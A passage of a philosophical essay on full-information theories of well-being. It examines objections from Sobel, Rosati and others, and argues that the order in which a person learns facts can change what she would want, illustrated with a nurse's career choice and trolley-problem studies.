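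Lonnie can improve without understanding any of this. After drinking the milk he feels much worse, then notices a sign for 7-Up and wants it because it is familiar. He drinks two bottles, feels better within a few hours, and buys more. The next time he is ill abroad, he may look for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he wants clear liquids when he feels this way and no longer wants milk. Railton calls this process the "wants/interests mechanism", through which people tend to keep wants that lead to satisfying results and lose those that don't, often without knowing why.

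Railton thinks the mechanism is real mainly because humans rely more on wants than on instincts, and the species would probably not have survived if experience couldn't bring those wants even roughly into line with what people need. He thinks the mechanism can work for more than basic needs. For example, a student who expected to become a mathematician may take courses in both mathematics and philosophy and come to prefer philosophy because it suits her better. If the mechanism exists, he would also expect people to judge their own interests better than outsiders usually do, and to improve with experience.

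Railton acknowledges that people can live a normal lifespan without discovering some of their most basic interests. He adds that human desires evolved in conditions very different from today's, so people may now want things that don't satisfy them. Elsewhere in the paper, he notes that people keep eating more sugar even in societies where they know it is bad for their health.

The mechanism also gives only limited support to a full-information account, because a hedonist could accept it too. Lonnie learns from feeling better or worse, so a hedonist could say that his wants are drifting towards pleasure and away from pain, with no need for an informed self. Railton says only that what a person would want for himself if informed should "correlate well" with physical and psychological well-being. Lonnie's case doesn't decide between the two theories, because that would take cases in which people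 who knew exactly how each option would feel still wanted the less pleasant one for themselves.

Trial and error is also of little use to Lena, because she can't move to the city ten times and see how it usually turns out. She can learn from others, such as the nurses who moved and would do it again. Railton thinks that culture makes up for some of the limits of individual experience, although he adds that it can also teach people to want things that are bad for them. Sidgwick's contented pig is a reason to be cautious about the nurses' example. Five years in research may have shown them what was good for them all along, or it may have changed them into people who like research. Their satisfaction is evidence in favor of going, but we can't tell from it which of these happened.

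### What Railton adds to Brandt, and what both leave open

Railton says he learned from Brandt's work on rational desire, though he suspected Brandt would find much of the result "wrong-headed". Brandt's own example, which Velleman retells, is close to Lena's. A Harvard professor has been offered a job in Los Angeles, and Brandt recommends that he ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. On Railton's account, the professor should ask what his informed self would want him to want, given the habits and anxieties he still has. This is the better question if the therapy would change him in ways the move would not.

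The change also helps with desires that information can't change, such as the craving of Sennett's alcoholic. Railton asks whether the informed alcoholic would want to have the craving, not whether he would still have it, and most people in his position would badly want to be rid of it. Railton can therefore say that drink is not good for the alcoholic, whereas Brandt could say only that the alcoholic's other desires outweigh the craving.

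Both accounts still need to say which facts count. Brandt's limit of publicly available evidence is fairly clear, but Railton's list of what A+ knows ends with "and so on", which leaves its extent uncertain. The informed Lena might know whether Lena herself will still be in research after ten years, which would give her advice the benefit of hindsight. Or she might know only what share of trainees stay that long, and then she has to decide whether the odds are good enough. Two people with the same information could disagree about that because one is more willing to take risks.

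It is also unclear what kind of knowledge the person needs. Brandt relies on repetition and vividness, and Railton on unlimited imagination. Shemmer describes a more demanding version, in which the informed self must have lived each of the lives available to her, because otherwise she couldn't know how each would affect her. Someone who has imagined long days alone at a screen may know less about them than someone who has spent a year that way. Living every life would supply the missing knowledge if one person could do it and still compare them.

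Finally, both accounts have to say which version of the actual person they start from. Lena tonight differs from Lena after a bad shift or after a year of training. Railton deals with part of this in a footnote, saying that something is good for a person at a time if the facts that make it so exist at that time. He leaves aside the questions raised by changes in a person's interests over the years. But his footnote implies that Lena's choice could change what is good for her. Staying at home might be best for her this evening, but a year after moving, when the dread has gone and she has friends in the research group, staying in the city might be best.

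## Whether one person could hold all the relevant information

A full-information account requires there to be an answer to what a person would want if she knew what each of her possible lives would be like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that nobody could know all this and still be fit to choose. Fifteen years later, he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of a person's good, but he thought it would damage them if there were no intelligible way to give a person Sidgwick's "perfect forecast" of her options.

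Sobel considers three ways the informed self might learn about her possible lives, and he finds a different fault in each. She might learn about them from reports. She might live them and remember the earlier lives while living the later ones. Or she might live them but forget each life as it ends, then recover all the memories afterwards.

### What a report leaves out

On the report model, the informed self studies a description of each life, which can be as long and accurate as anyone likes. Sobel objects that she would still lack experiential information, which is knowledge of what it is like to live a life. Lena could read a diary by every member of the research group, and a minute-by-minute record of their working day, without knowing how the long hours alone would feel to her.

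According to the website Philosophy Break, the philosopher L. A. Paul, writing about real decisions, calls an experience transformative if it changes a person profoundly and she can't know what it is like until she has it. Becoming a parent is a common example.

Paul's argument is about people who have not yet chosen, so it doesn't show that an informed self who has already had the experience is impossible. But it helps to explain why living the lives creates a separate problem. A man who eats pineapple learns what it tastes like and remains much as he was, so he can go on to try mango. But a woman who raises a child learns what parenthood is like by becoming a parent, and she can't then live a childless life as the woman she would otherwise have been.

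### Living the lives one after another

On the serial model, the informed self lives each of her possible lives in turn and keeps her memories as she goes. Sobel's example is that a person has many possible first kisses, with different people and at different ages, and a perfect forecast would have to include them all. After several, she can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines a person whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of John F. Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect on her only the first time.

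Besides the problem of novelty, memories of one life would change Lena's experience of the other. If she stays in her town, never having worked in research will be part of what her life is like. An informed Lena who had already lived the city life would bring her memories of it back to the ward. On a slow shift she might miss the laboratory or be glad to have left it, but a Lena who had never left town would feel neither. If she lived the town life first, her memories of it would distort her experience of the city life instead, which makes this an extreme case of order-dependence.

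The distortion might be small enough to ignore if the informed self had only two lives to compare. Knowing what it is like to work in a laboratory would change little about how most of a nurse's day feels. But the informed self is supposed to know about every life open to her, and after a thousand childhoods she could no longer experience one as a child does. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds that repetition changes people's reactions, so she might end up bored, bitter or indifferent. She would then be tired of lives that the actual person would live only once.

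### Forgetting each life and remembering it later

The amnesia model deals with this by wiping the informed self's memory before each life, so that she experiences every first kiss as her first. Once she has lived all the lives, she gets the memories back and makes her choice. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality while it lasts and remembers vividly on waking.

Sobel objects that the informed self has to judge the lives from a viewpoint very different from the ones she had while living them. A woman of forty may remember in detail how thrilled she was to win a swimming badge at seven, but she now knows what a swimming badge amounts to, and the memory strikes her as sweet rather than thrilling. An informed self with thousands of lives to look back on would be in this position with nearly everything she remembered. If one of Lena's possible lives included a major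 discovery, a good week on the ward might look dull beside it. Or, having seen many careers end, she might think that discoveries matter less than friends.

A wider view can change a person's reaction, and we need some way to tell whether the change corrects an error or just reflects a different standpoint. The woman of forty isn't making a mistake about the badge, and perhaps the informed Lena would be right about the ward. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts partly on the ground that someone with a good enough memory could appreciate viewpoints she no longer shares. A hedonist can say that the child's thrill was as real as it felt, so the adult would be wrong to discount it. But if the informed self's wants determine what is good, there is nothing else to check her reaction against.

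Sobel also suggests that so many lives might drive the informed self mad, or that she might find her actual self's existence so limited that she wished that self dead. These worries are less serious, because a full-information theorist can stipulate that the informed self has a sturdy, tolerant mind. But each stipulation describes what she is like rather than what she knows. Velleman, whom Campbell quotes on this point, notes that an actual person's psychology would have to change significantly before she could know everything, and that many different changes might make this possible. If one set of changes would leave her preferring the city and another the town, we need a reason to choose one set over the other, and the facts about the two lives don't provide it.

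### Verdicts that change over time

Fully informed versions of the same person could also disagree with one another. Sobel calls this the problem of "too many voices", and Campbell illustrates it with Susan, who is fifty. We could ask what she would have wanted for herself if fully informed at five, at twenty or now. Even if we think she will be best placed to judge at the end of her life, her life could end in an enormous number of ways, and the informed Susans at the end of those different lives may not agree.

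The obvious choice is Susan as she is when she has to decide. For Lena, this would be her informed self on the evening she asks the assistant. That choice is reasonable, but the informed Lena may still change her mind later in the week. Shemmer points out that nobody can ever fully possess the information that comes with living one more moment. He also thinks her experiences don't settle which preferences she ought to have, so she could change her preferences without having been mistaken at either time.

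Asking someone who has lived the life doesn't always help either. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Each of her possible future selves would have experience of the life she led but would recommend the other one.

A theorist could pick a moment, say the first hour after the informed self recovers her memories, and let her verdict at that moment decide. It is hard to see why that hour should matter more than the next one. He could also combine the verdicts she gives at different moments, but then he has to say how much weight each one gets. This is a difficulty only if the verdicts conflict, and every informed Lena would presumably warn her off the petrol. But subjectivists can't easily promise agreement in harder cases, since they deny that any fact about the two careers requires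 an informed person to prefer one of them.

### Rosati: who is left to choose

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. A person who takes one path will come to love and hate different things than she would have on the other. Rosati argues that a full-information account fails for these choices even if one mind could somehow hold all the experiences, because no suitable person would exist to compare them.

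Norlin, in his review, explains the argument through a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. This only superficially resembles choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because someone who picks licorice keeps the tastes she had before, whereas someone who picks the obtuse life chooses to choke off her own sensitivity. To appreciate both lives fully, an informed self would have to feel other people's hurts and pleasures in the first and be comfortable not noticing them in the second. She would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

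Campbell asks why the informed self must appreciate both lives at once. He accepts that nobody could feel a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment. He replies that nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, yet people still know which they like better. This is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't answer Rosati's main concern. Someone comparing ice creams has the same palate throughout. If the informed self becomes sympathetic for one life and obtuse for the next, we still have to say what she is like when she chooses between them.

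We could let her return to her actual character between lives. An obtuse man's informed self would then be obtuse whenever he chose. He would remember having cared about his friends' feelings, but he might remember it as a temporary disturbance. Campbell expects that living through other people's viewpoints would gradually make him less obtuse. It might well, but then a more sympathetic man would be choosing, and we should expect him to choose sympathy. Whether the obtuse man has any reason to listen to him is a separate question about the informed self's authority.

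Norlin objects that Rosati doesn't prove that her ideal advisor is impossible. In the end, he says, she can only insist that trying to imagine such a person leads to vexing problems. Ordinary life also gives some reason to think that one person can compare very different lives. A man who was careless of others at twenty and considerate at forty can usually say something sensible about both ways of living, and he still has a definite personality. He doesn't fully appreciate the earlier life, since he can no longer enjoy being oblivious to others. So Rosati's argument is strong against the idea that one settled character could appreciate both lives perfectly, but much weaker against the sort of comparison people actually make.

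One response is to let the informed self be imperfect. If she only had to be roughly right, a spoiled first kiss or a faded memory would do little harm. But she can be roughly right only if there is a right answer for her to be close to. Small errors are acceptable if informed wants *track* a person's good. But if they *constitute* it, real people's partly informed wants are roughly right only because they come close to what a fully informed person would want, so such a person must still be possible.

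### Comparing lives in pairs

Campbell makes the most detailed attempt to rescue the amnesia model. He gives the informed self an ability he calls "perspective-hopping". She can enter any of a person's possible lives, forget everything else while living it, and repeat the experience as often as she wants. She then compares the lives two at a time. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, none for each it loses, and one when she can't tell the two lives apart with confidence.

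The method uses points because "too close to call" is not transitive. Suppose she finds lives X and Y too close to call, and also Y and Z, but is sure that X is better than Z. X then scores three points, Y two and Z one, so the scores fully rank three lives that her direct comparisons ranked only in part.

Campbell avoids Rosati's problem by asking the informed self which life felt more satisfying from the inside, rather than which one she wants. He thinks there is a fact about this before she gives her opinion. A person can be wrong about which of two meals she enjoyed more, and the repeated comparisons are meant to remove such errors. It therefore makes little difference whose informed self does the comparing or how she became informed, and Campbell suggests that even a lab rat might manage the task by pressing levers.

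So Campbell denies that the chooser needs a settled character from which to prefer one life to another. As a result, he no longer has a full-information account of a person's good, and he doesn't claim to have one. He ranks lives only by how they feel. He acknowledges that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, which most people would hopefully not want for themselves if they were fully informed. The life of a woman whose husband is secretly having an affair may also rank highly if she never finds out, though she might not want such a marriage if she knew. Campbell also says that if there were no fact about how satisfying a life is, the problem of too many voices would return, and he knows of no adequate solution to it.

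A full-information theorist might try to apply the scoring system to wants. The system works for satisfaction because Campbell assumes that every life has a place on a single scale. If the informed self is equally good at telling lives apart all along that scale, the scores can never put a less satisfying life above a more satisfying one. Without such a scale, the scores can rank one life above another even when the informed self has no preference between them. Suppose the informed Lena has no preference between any version of her nursing life and any version of her research life. Suppose also that the list of lives includes her best nursing life with a hundred slightly worse variants, and her best research life with only one. Her best nursing life then scores higher than her best research life, with 202 points to 103, only because the list contains more inferior versions of it.

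### Judging a life without living it

In his 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa rejects the starting premise of Sobel's argument, that the informed self has to live the lives. He thinks propositional knowledge, the sort a person can state, is enough to judge a life accurately, and he doubts that knowing what an experience is like is itself a way of evaluating it. If he is right, the report model works.

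This reply is partly right. The informed version of a man who has never tried pineapple could know from facts about his taste buds and history that he would love it, and so could want some without tasting it. But he already wants things he enjoys, whereas Lena has no settled desire that her two careers would be competing ways to satisfy. She might learn from a complete report that she would be lonely and proud in the city and comfortable and restless at home, but the report would leave out what the loneliness is like, and how much she minds it may depend on that. Tupa's reply also weakens the case for idealizing, since Sobel's reason for caring about informed desires was that they respond to what an option is really like, including how it feels.

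Imagining a life accurately might preserve the feeling of it without the need to live it. According to Sobel, the philosopher David Lewis required only an accurate imagination of the idealized person, not knowledge of every true proposition. If the informed Lena could imagine a first kiss exactly as it would feel to someone who had never had one, her own experience wouldn't spoil it, which helps with the serial model's problem. But when she stops imagining and has to choose, she is again looking back at an experience from outside it, as she was on the amnesia model.

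Shemmer grants that Sobel and Rosati's argument succeeds against Railton's view as it is usually stated. He says his own version escapes the argument but doesn't explain how, though the reason is fairly clear. The actual person can reasonably accept the advice only if it rests on goals she has or ought to have and on information that others could check in principle. Her informed self therefore can't base the advice on private experience, and so doesn't need to collect any.

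Shemmer acknowledges that his version of the account conflicts with a common intuition. He imagines that he is in the mood for an action movie and goes to the new Bond film. The film is good, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. His informed self knows this would happen. But he couldn't have found out beforehand that his tastes were about to change, so on Shemmer's version the informed self can't reasonably want him to want the drama he could have seen instead. Most of us would say that the drama would have been better for him. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the account or that intuition.

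He could soften the result a little. If the last six action films had all affected him this way, that record would be evidence anyone could check, and he wants to enjoy his evening. Shemmer replies to a similar suggestion that a desire theory can't appeal to pleasure, because it is supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are. That seems too strict, since a person can want to enjoy herself without a theory of enjoyment. But the suggestion helps only where there is a record, and neither Lena nor anyone with exactly her history has moved to a distant city before.

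### Asking for less than full information

Murphy observes that Sobel and Rosati both object to the requirement of *full* information, and that an account requiring less might avoid their objections. This seems right, and it fits the reasons people have for trusting informed desires. In one of Loeb's examples, his desire to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard would weaken if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. That one fact would be enough, even if he had never lived as a lifeguard.

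Brandt's account already has a limit of this kind, since it counts only the information available to the person. Norlin proposes another limit, in which being fully informed means knowing everything one is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", which a person can meet without becoming a chameleon, by being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

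Loeb objects that if we restrict the information to the science of a person's own day, her good will depend implausibly on that science. A man who took up smoking in 1920 had little evidence that it could give him lung cancer. If only the available information counts, he might have wanted to smoke after considering all of it, and smoking would then have been good for him. But it would be bad for his grandson in 1970, even if the two had the same lungs and tastes. It is much more natural to say that smoking was bad for both of them and that the grandfather had no way of knowing.

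Norlin's limit has a similar fault. People differ in how much they can take in, and a choice doesn't become better for someone because she can't understand what is wrong with it. A modest account probably identifies what it is *reasonable* for a person to choose, which is useful, but the man in 1920 could smoke reasonably and still harm himself.

A better way to reduce the requirement is to include every fact, known or not, that bears on the options the person faces, and to ignore her other possible lives. Lena is choosing between two careers, so her informed self needs to know the cancer risks of each but doesn't need to experience life as a monk. Shemmer doubts in passing that a person must know about all the alternatives before her desires are well grounded. Limiting the facts this way answers most of what Loeb says about the time required, because Lena's informed self considers two lives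 instead of a million, and it avoids his point about the science of the day. It doesn't solve Rosati's problem, which arises even with two lives if they are different enough. It also leaves open which facts bear on the options, because Lena might see both careers differently if she knew about a third.

### Lives with no ranking

The remaining reply is to accept that informed selves sometimes disagree. If some equally well-informed Lenas would choose research and others nursing, perhaps neither life is better for her. On this view, Sobel and Rosati are wrong to expect a full-information account to rank every pair of lives. An account can be good without doing so, just as a good definition of baldness can leave some cases undecided.

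This is a stronger claim than that the two lives lack a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that we can sometimes correctly judge one thing better than another even when we can't measure by how much. Lena might be sure that she preferred the city without being able to quantify her preference. If the lives are incomparable, there is no correct comparison for her to be sure of. Ruth Chang lists ignorance, the lack of a common measure and incomparability as three explanations of hard choices that seem attractive at first. A fully informed Lena isn't ignorant, so if she still finds the choice hard, one of the other explanations looks more likely.

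Incomparable lives also differ from equally good ones. If the two careers were equally good, an extra week of holiday a year in the research post should make it the better choice. Many people who find a choice like Lena's hard would still find it hard after such an offer.

I think incomparability is plausible for some pairs of lives, but a full-information theorist can't infer it from every disagreement between informed selves. One informed Lena may favor nursing because remembering so many solitary careers has tired her of them, and another may favor research because her memories of the ward came back less vividly. Their disagreement would come from how they became informed, so it would be weak evidence about the two lives. To exclude such cases, the theorist needs to know which informed selves are in good condition to judge, and the serial and amnesia models failed to settle that.

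There is a drawback even if he can do this. The case for informed wants was strongest for choices between whole lives, because theories based on actual desires already handle petrol and cherry pie quite well. If the informed selves agree about the pie but disagree about most careers, marriages and cities, the account will help Lena least with the kind of question for which she seemed to need it.

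## Why the order of information changes what a person ends up wanting

Two versions of Lena could learn the same ten facts, without error, in different orders. One hears first that the research group studies the disease that fills her ward, and last that her mother will probably need daily care. The other hears about her mother first and the disease last. If one ends up wanting to stay and the other wants to go, Lena's desires are order-dependent, meaning that the same information leaves her with different desires when she receives it in a different order. Because both versions know the same facts, a defender of a full-information account can't settle their disagreement by asking which of them is better informed.

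### Facts as operations on desires

We can treat each fact as an operation that takes a person's present desires and returns new ones. Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Adding 3 and adding 5 commute, but doubling a number and adding 3 to it do not. Starting from 10, doubling first gives 23 and adding first gives 26. Lena could learn ten facts in more than 3.6 million orders, and unless the facts commute in their effect on her desires, there may be no single answer to what she would want if she knew all ten.

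The order of information doesn't change what a person ends up believing if she revises her beliefs correctly. Suppose Lena thinks the odds are even that she would still be in research after ten years. She then learns something that is four times as likely to be true of people who stay as of people who leave. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, she should multiply her odds by four, to 4 to 1, or 80%. Next she learns something that is four times as likely to be true of people who leave, so she divides by four and returns to even odds. In the other order, her odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%, and then return to even. If the second piece of evidence partly repeats the first, she should count only what it adds, but her final odds will still be the same in either order.

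How much a fact changes a belief can depend on what the person already thinks, even when the order of the facts doesn't matter. The evidence that took Lena from 80% down to 50% would take someone who was 99% sure down only to about 96%. The order doesn't matter under Bayes's rule because the same evidence always multiplies the odds by the same amount.

Since the informed self makes no errors of reasoning, her beliefs should not depend on the order in which she learned the facts. If her desires do, the cause must be the way desires and attention respond to information. Most nurses who made Lena's move describe the first year as lonely, and most of them say five years later that they would do it again. If Lena hears about the loneliness first, she may think of it as something people are glad to have gone through. If she hears about it second, she may spend the rest of the evening picturing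 herself alone in a rented room. She believes both facts either way, but the order affects which one she dwells on.

### How two facts can leave Lena at 0.32 or 0.68

In 1992, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn described a "belief-adjustment model" in which a person adjusts her opinion as each new item of information arrives. In one form of the model, the size of the adjustment depends on the contrast between the item and her current opinion. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, explain that the stronger a person's belief, the more bad news weakens it and the less good news strengthens it. Hogarth and Einhorn meant the model to describe beliefs, so applying it to desires is a further assumption.

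Suppose Lena's leaning towards leaving is a number from 0 (set on staying) to 1 (set on going), and that she starts at 0.5. A favorable fact of strength 0.6, such as the one about the disease, adds 0.6 × (1 − her current leaning). An unfavorable fact of the same strength, such as the one about her mother, subtracts 0.6 × her current leaning.

| Order | After the first fact | After the second fact |
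|---|---|---|
| Disease, then mother | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Mother, then disease | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

So Lena ends up wanting to stay if she hears about her mother last, and wanting to go if she hears about the disease last. Her leaning first rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same amount her belief rose after the 4-to-1 evidence. Bayes's rule would then have brought her back to 0.5. In the contrast model she drops to 0.32, because bad news lowers her leaning more when it is higher, and the good news had raised it.

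The gap between the two results is 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6. In this model, when two facts are on opposite sides, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of their strengths, wherever Lena starts. Strong facts on opposite sides therefore produce the largest gaps. When facts are on the same side, the order makes no difference, since each favorable fact removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1, and removing the shares in either order gives the same result.

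Weaker facts can also add up to a large difference. On a natural reading, four of Lena's ten facts favor leaving: most trainees finish, the group studies her patients' disease, her ward will probably close, and most nurses would make the move again. The other six favor staying. If each fact has a strength of 0.2, she ends at about 0.21 when the four favorable facts come first and about 0.64 when they come last.

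### What happens when people get facts in different orders

Experiments on belief broadly support the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that when the evidence conflicted, people gave too much weight to whatever they heard last. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people judged whether planes were hostile or commercial from two clues shown one after the other, the plane's route and its identification. They practiced on a series of planes, learning the right answer each time, but the order of the clues still affected their judgments.

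Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent order effects either. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that when tax professionals judged how to treat ambiguous items, the order of information influenced only the experienced ones, and the client's wishes influenced only the inexperienced ones.

A full-information theorist can set these results aside because they show people making mistakes. A plane is either hostile or not, and a person who reasoned correctly would reach the same estimate whichever order the evidence came in. Moral judgments about difficult cases are more like Lena's wants, since there is no agreed answer to check them against.

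*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) compared how professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged several kinds of moral scenario. One kind was the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Changing the order of the scenarios changed philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed the other groups' judgments.

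In a later, larger study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. They rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Switch averaged 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, so the order moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. Push hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The share of people who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

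Later work has reproduced the pattern. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) gave Switch and Push to 162 people recruited online. People judged Switch less acceptable after reading Push, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, but reading Switch first did not detectably change their judgments of Push. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that other studies have also confirmed the findings about philosophers.

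These results don't quite establish order-dependence. People who saw Switch first rated it before they had read Push, so they had less information than people who saw it second. The theorist can say the groups differed in what information they had, not just in its order. This reply is less convincing for the 77% of philosophers who already knew about trolley problems, and the order affected them as much as it affected the rest.

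A stricter test would ask for a verdict only after everyone had read the same cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this in their first study by asking, after the scenarios, about the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch before Push, compared with 46% if they had seen Push first. This result did not replicate in the second study, where 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the other scenarios in the questionnaire may explain why the two studies differed. The evidence is good that order changes people's reactions as they read the cases, but much weaker that the change remains once they have read them all. None of these experiments asked people what they wanted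 for their own lives.

### Would more thought remove the effect?

Brandt would answer that Lena has to bring the facts to mind repeatedly, not just hear them once. If what she wants depends on which fact she heard last, that effect may fade over months of reflection.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested a mild version of this idea. They told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and think about different versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. The median time people spent on the first scenario rose from 49 seconds to 98, but the order effects did not shrink. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating in one order and 56% did in the other. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, but there were only 99 specialists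 and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Ninety-eight seconds is much less time than Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would take. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say the result surprised them, and they still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would have changed her verdict with the order. Another part of their study gives Brandt some support. They asked people to choose between a safe rescue program and a gamble, and described the results either as lives saved or as deaths. The wording strongly affected people's first choice. People who had already answered a similar question in the opposite wording split more evenly, which suggests that seeing a choice described both ways can weaken the effect of either description.

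But repetition would not help Lena if her desires followed the contrast model. If she went over the two facts in turn, again and again, her leaning would soon settle into a cycle, rising to about 0.71 whenever she thought about the disease and falling to about 0.29 whenever she thought about her mother. Repetition removes the influence of her starting point but not that of the last fact. In practice the facts would probably move her less as they grew familiar, so the swings would get smaller. The early rounds, when the facts still had their full effect, would then have more influence on where she ended up.

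A theorist might instead stipulate that the informed self is calm, but that won't be enough if order can change what people notice even when they feel little. It would work if order effects came from lingering feelings, and Mihailov and colleagues discuss an explanation of that kind, in which the horror of pushing someone carries over to Switch. They think their own results favor a different explanation, that reading Push draws people's attention to how the action leads to the death, and that people then notice the same connection in Switch. To reduce the emotion, they replaced the victims with teacups and asked 311 people whether to break one cup to save five. Order still affected the answers, this time in both versions.

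### Is order-dependence irrational?

Full-information accounts already assume that the informed self reasons without error, so perhaps they can exclude order-dependence as one more error. If Lena would want different things depending on the order in which she heard the facts, something seems to have gone wrong.

For beliefs, Bayes's rule gives Lena even odds, so 32% and 68% would both be mistakes. No comparable rule gives the correct strength for a desire. The theorist could require only that the same facts leave her with the same desires whatever their order, but too many patterns of response would meet that requirement. Lena could combine the two facts before responding, let them cancel out, and stay at 0.5. Or she could always treat facts about her family as if she had heard them last, and end at 0.32 every time. To choose between these patterns, we need to know how much her mother's care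 should count against the research, which her informed desires were supposed to settle.

The same problem arises if the informed self takes in every fact at once, because the theorist still has to say how the facts combine. The actual Lena is disposed to react to facts as she attends to them, but she probably has no dispositions that settle how she would react to millions at once. The theorist would have to give her some, and different choices could produce different wants.

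### Varying the order

Sobel describes how a careful tester would find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. The tester would cleanse the person's palate between flavors, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoiled the first one. The tester can do all this without knowing which flavor should come out best. Sobel thinks the procedure gives the person a more accurate impression of what eating each flavor would be like, and that idealization has the same purpose.

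This is a good reply to some order effects. Toothpaste distorts the first flavor, so varying the order corrects a false impression. Having just thought about her mother might similarly make Lena imagine the city as lonelier than it would be. Hearing the facts again in another order could correct that.

It doesn't help if both versions of Lena have an accurate picture of both lives and differ only in how much they mind the loneliness, because there is then no false impression to remove. Cleansing a palate is also much easier than undoing what Lena has learned. Once she has heard about her mother, she can't hear about the disease as if she hadn't. The tester would have to wipe her memory between rounds, as on the amnesia model, and she would still have to make up her mind after the memories came back.

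The theorist could have Lena toss a coin to decide which fact comes first, giving her an equal chance of ending at 0.32 or 0.68. A condition in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) shows why this is attractive. The paper proves that a person can expect to gain by pausing to work out her values in more detail, provided that her present valuation of an option equals the valuation she expects to have afterwards. If Lena knows that the favorable fact will come first, and knows how she reacts, she can predict that her leaning will drop from 0.5 to 0.32. With the coin, her expected leaning stays at 0.5.

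Lena may therefore have good reason to prefer a random order to one that somebody has chosen for her. But a random order can be unbiased without showing what is good for her. If her good is whatever she wants once informed, a coin flip would determine whether leaving was good for her, which is hard to believe. London and Mohseni's result also covers only people who are spelling out commitments they already have. They set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and moving to the city might be one.

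Averaging over all the orders avoids choosing one by coin toss. With ten facts of strength 0.2, four for leaving and six against, the average final leaning is about 0.41, which mildly favors staying. But few if any of the informed Lenas would have exactly that leaning, so it isn't obviously what she would want. The theorist would also have to justify counting every order equally, since some orders make the facts easier to understand, for instance by keeping the pay next to the rents, while others scatter them at random.

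### Counting only what holds under every order

I think the best reply is to give up looking for the right order and count something as good for a person if she would want it whatever order the facts came in. If she would want it after some orders but not others, it is indeterminate whether it is good for her. This resembles the suggestion that Brandt should count a desire as rational only if it survives every accurate way of representing the facts. The view doesn't require choosing an order at random or averaging across orders. It can leave some cases undecided, as a good definition of baldness can.

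In easy cases, the order of the facts shouldn't matter. No order would leave a sensible man wanting to drink the petrol. The contrast model gets this wrong. Suppose the news about the petrol has the maximum strength of 1 and takes his desire for the drink down to 0. If he then heard that the glass was nicely chilled, a favorable fact of strength 0.6, the model would put his desire back up to 0.6. People don't react like that, because learning that the glass contains petrol makes its temperature irrelevant. So the model suits facts that weigh against each other, like the ones about Lena's mother and the research, but not facts that make other facts irrelevant. Facts of this second kind can give a verdict that holds in every order.

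The trolley experiments suggest a similar division. On average, people rated Push on the bad side of neutral in both orders, while the average rating for Switch fell on different sides of neutral depending on the order. If we counted only verdicts that hold in both orders, we would keep the one about Push and drop the one about Switch. These are group averages, though, and each person saw the cases in only one order, so the experiments can't show exactly how many people would have changed their minds. The difference between 24% and 45% suggests that at least a fifth of people would have answered differently in the other order about whether the two cases deserved the same rating.

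The contrast model implies that when the facts conflict, few verdicts would survive a change in the order of the facts. If Lena has a fact stronger than 0.5 on each side, whichever of them comes last always decides the verdict, so it is indeterminate however many other facts she has. If all ten facts have a strength of 0.2 and she starts at 0.5, a verdict holds in every order only if at least eight of them point the same way, and hers divide four to six. These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, since they depend on an invented example and a model of belief. Still, in any model where the order of conflicting facts matters, a verdict will tend to be determinate only when the facts strongly favor one side.

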